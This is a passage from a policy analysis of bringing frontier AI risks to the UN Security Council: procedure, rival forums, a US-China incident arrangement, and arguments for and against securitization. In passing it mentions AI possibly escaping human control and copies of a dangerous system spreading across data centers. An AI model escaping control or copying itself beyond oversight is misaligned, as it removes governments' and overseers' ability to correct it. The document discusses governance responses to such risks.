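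In the debate, Guterres asked for far more than the Council was considering. According to Xinhua, he called for common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight. He also told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace. India's ambassador called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict (Deccan Chronicle, *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts*, 2026).

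The sponsor of a Council meeting on AI needs a supportive president and a concept note. The alphabetical rotation gives Portugal the presidency in January 2027, Trinidad and Tobago in March, the United Kingdom in April and France in December. Any of them could hold a signature event on AI. Security Council Report suggests that interested members make voluntary commitments, such as an annual open debate on technology and a short handover note from one president to the next.

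The only texts that need agreement are the concept note, which the president controls, and perhaps a joint statement by willing members. No member can veto the meeting. If China, Russia, the United States, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe all refused to support the agenda, the other ten members could still adopt it, since that takes nine votes. The meeting would not go ahead if two of those ten also withheld their support.

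The clearest sign of failure is a series of meetings at which the same governments repeat the same proposals. Small arms are a useful warning, because the Council first debated them as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first thematic resolution on them only in 2013. Security Council Report treats this history as a hopeful model, because the Council gradually found a role that complemented the Assembly's. But a sponsor who thinks AI could escape human control within a few years cannot wait fourteen years for a resolution.

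Repeated meetings are most useful when each one prepares something specific. For example, a closed session on what governments would need to know in the first two days of an incident would help whoever drafted the emergency text.

### What the alternatives change

The General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue partly compete with the Council, but they can also help it. The panel can supply facts that no single government controls, and all states can discuss rules in the Dialogue. China and many developing countries would find it easier to support a Council text that cited both and left the rules to them.

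The Assembly has also begun to cover military AI, which the Dialogue leaves out. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN gathering on the subject, an informal exchange held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The gathering had no power to decide anything, but opponents can now say that the Assembly has a place for military AI too. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) found that in 2025 AI was on the agenda of many forums inside and outside the UN. A sponsor could reply that none of these forums is responsible for responding to an emergency.

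The arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents could matter more than any of these bodies, because it involves the two governments whose companies lead the field. The Center on International Cooperation calls it narrow. A sponsor should check its exact terms before planning around it, in particular:

- whether it covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks;
- whether each government must notify the other, and how quickly;
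- whether other affected countries would be told;
- whether it is binding, and whether either government can leave at will.

If the arrangement requires prompt notification, the Council could ask both governments to extend that notification to any country an incident affects. The Council has built on a deal made elsewhere before, when it unanimously endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement in July 2015, six days after the negotiators concluded it. But if the two governments prefer to handle incidents privately, they could use the arrangement as a reason to keep the Council out.

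### The case against securitizing AI at the Council

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, Brazil warned governments not to "over-securitise" the subject by concentrating discussion of it in the Council, but accepted that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents. There are four main reasons to share Brazil's concern.

The United States and China could each veto a new safety rule that limited their own companies, or changes to an existing one. An open-ended binding measure stays in force until the Council ends or amends it, so a single permanent member could keep an outdated rule in place. Because the technology changes every few months, this is a serious defect.

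Council members also do most of their bargaining in closed consultations with no public record. Much of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from reports that companies and researchers published. If governments treat such reports as security information, they may classify them, and other developers would learn less from each failure.

Framing AI as a military threat could make the danger worse. A government that hears its rival's AI described as a threat to peace has a reason to build its own AI faster and put its armed forces in charge. Stefan Elbe had a similar worry about framing AIDS as a security threat.

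Finally, 178 UN members have no seat on the Council, including India, which can speak in an open debate but cannot vote on the result. Guterres told the Council in November that most states had little say in the AI technologies that would shape their futures, and moving decisions to a body of fifteen would not change that.

### The case for it

The Council is permanently in session and can act within days when its members agree. A treaty on AI safety would probably take years to negotiate and longer to enter into force. The General Assembly can also meet at short notice, but it can only make recommendations to states.

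Council attention also brings in more powerful officials. If only technology ministries handle an AI incident, a head of government may not hear of it until the damage is done. This argument is weaker for AI than it was for AIDS in 2000. By September 2026, heads of government hardly needed the Council to tell them that AI mattered, since 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate mentioned it. The Council could still turn general concern into a decision about a particular event.

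The strongest argument for bringing advanced AI to the Council is that its decisions can bind even states that would never sign a treaty. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter also override those in other agreements. This would matter if a developer could avoid safety rules by moving to a country without any, or if copies of a dangerous system were running in data centers in a dozen countries. The Council would still depend on governments to enforce its decisions on companies.

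How persuasive either case is depends on what the Council would be deciding. The objections about the veto, secrecy and representation are most convincing when applied to setting permanent safety standards, which need frequent revision and the consent of the states that must apply them. They are less convincing when applied to responding to an emergency or keeping AI-assisted weapons from terrorists, where delay or one careless government could endanger everyone else. A government that wants testing rules for new models should negotiate them elsewhere and use the Council for emergencies and for keeping these weapons from terrorists.
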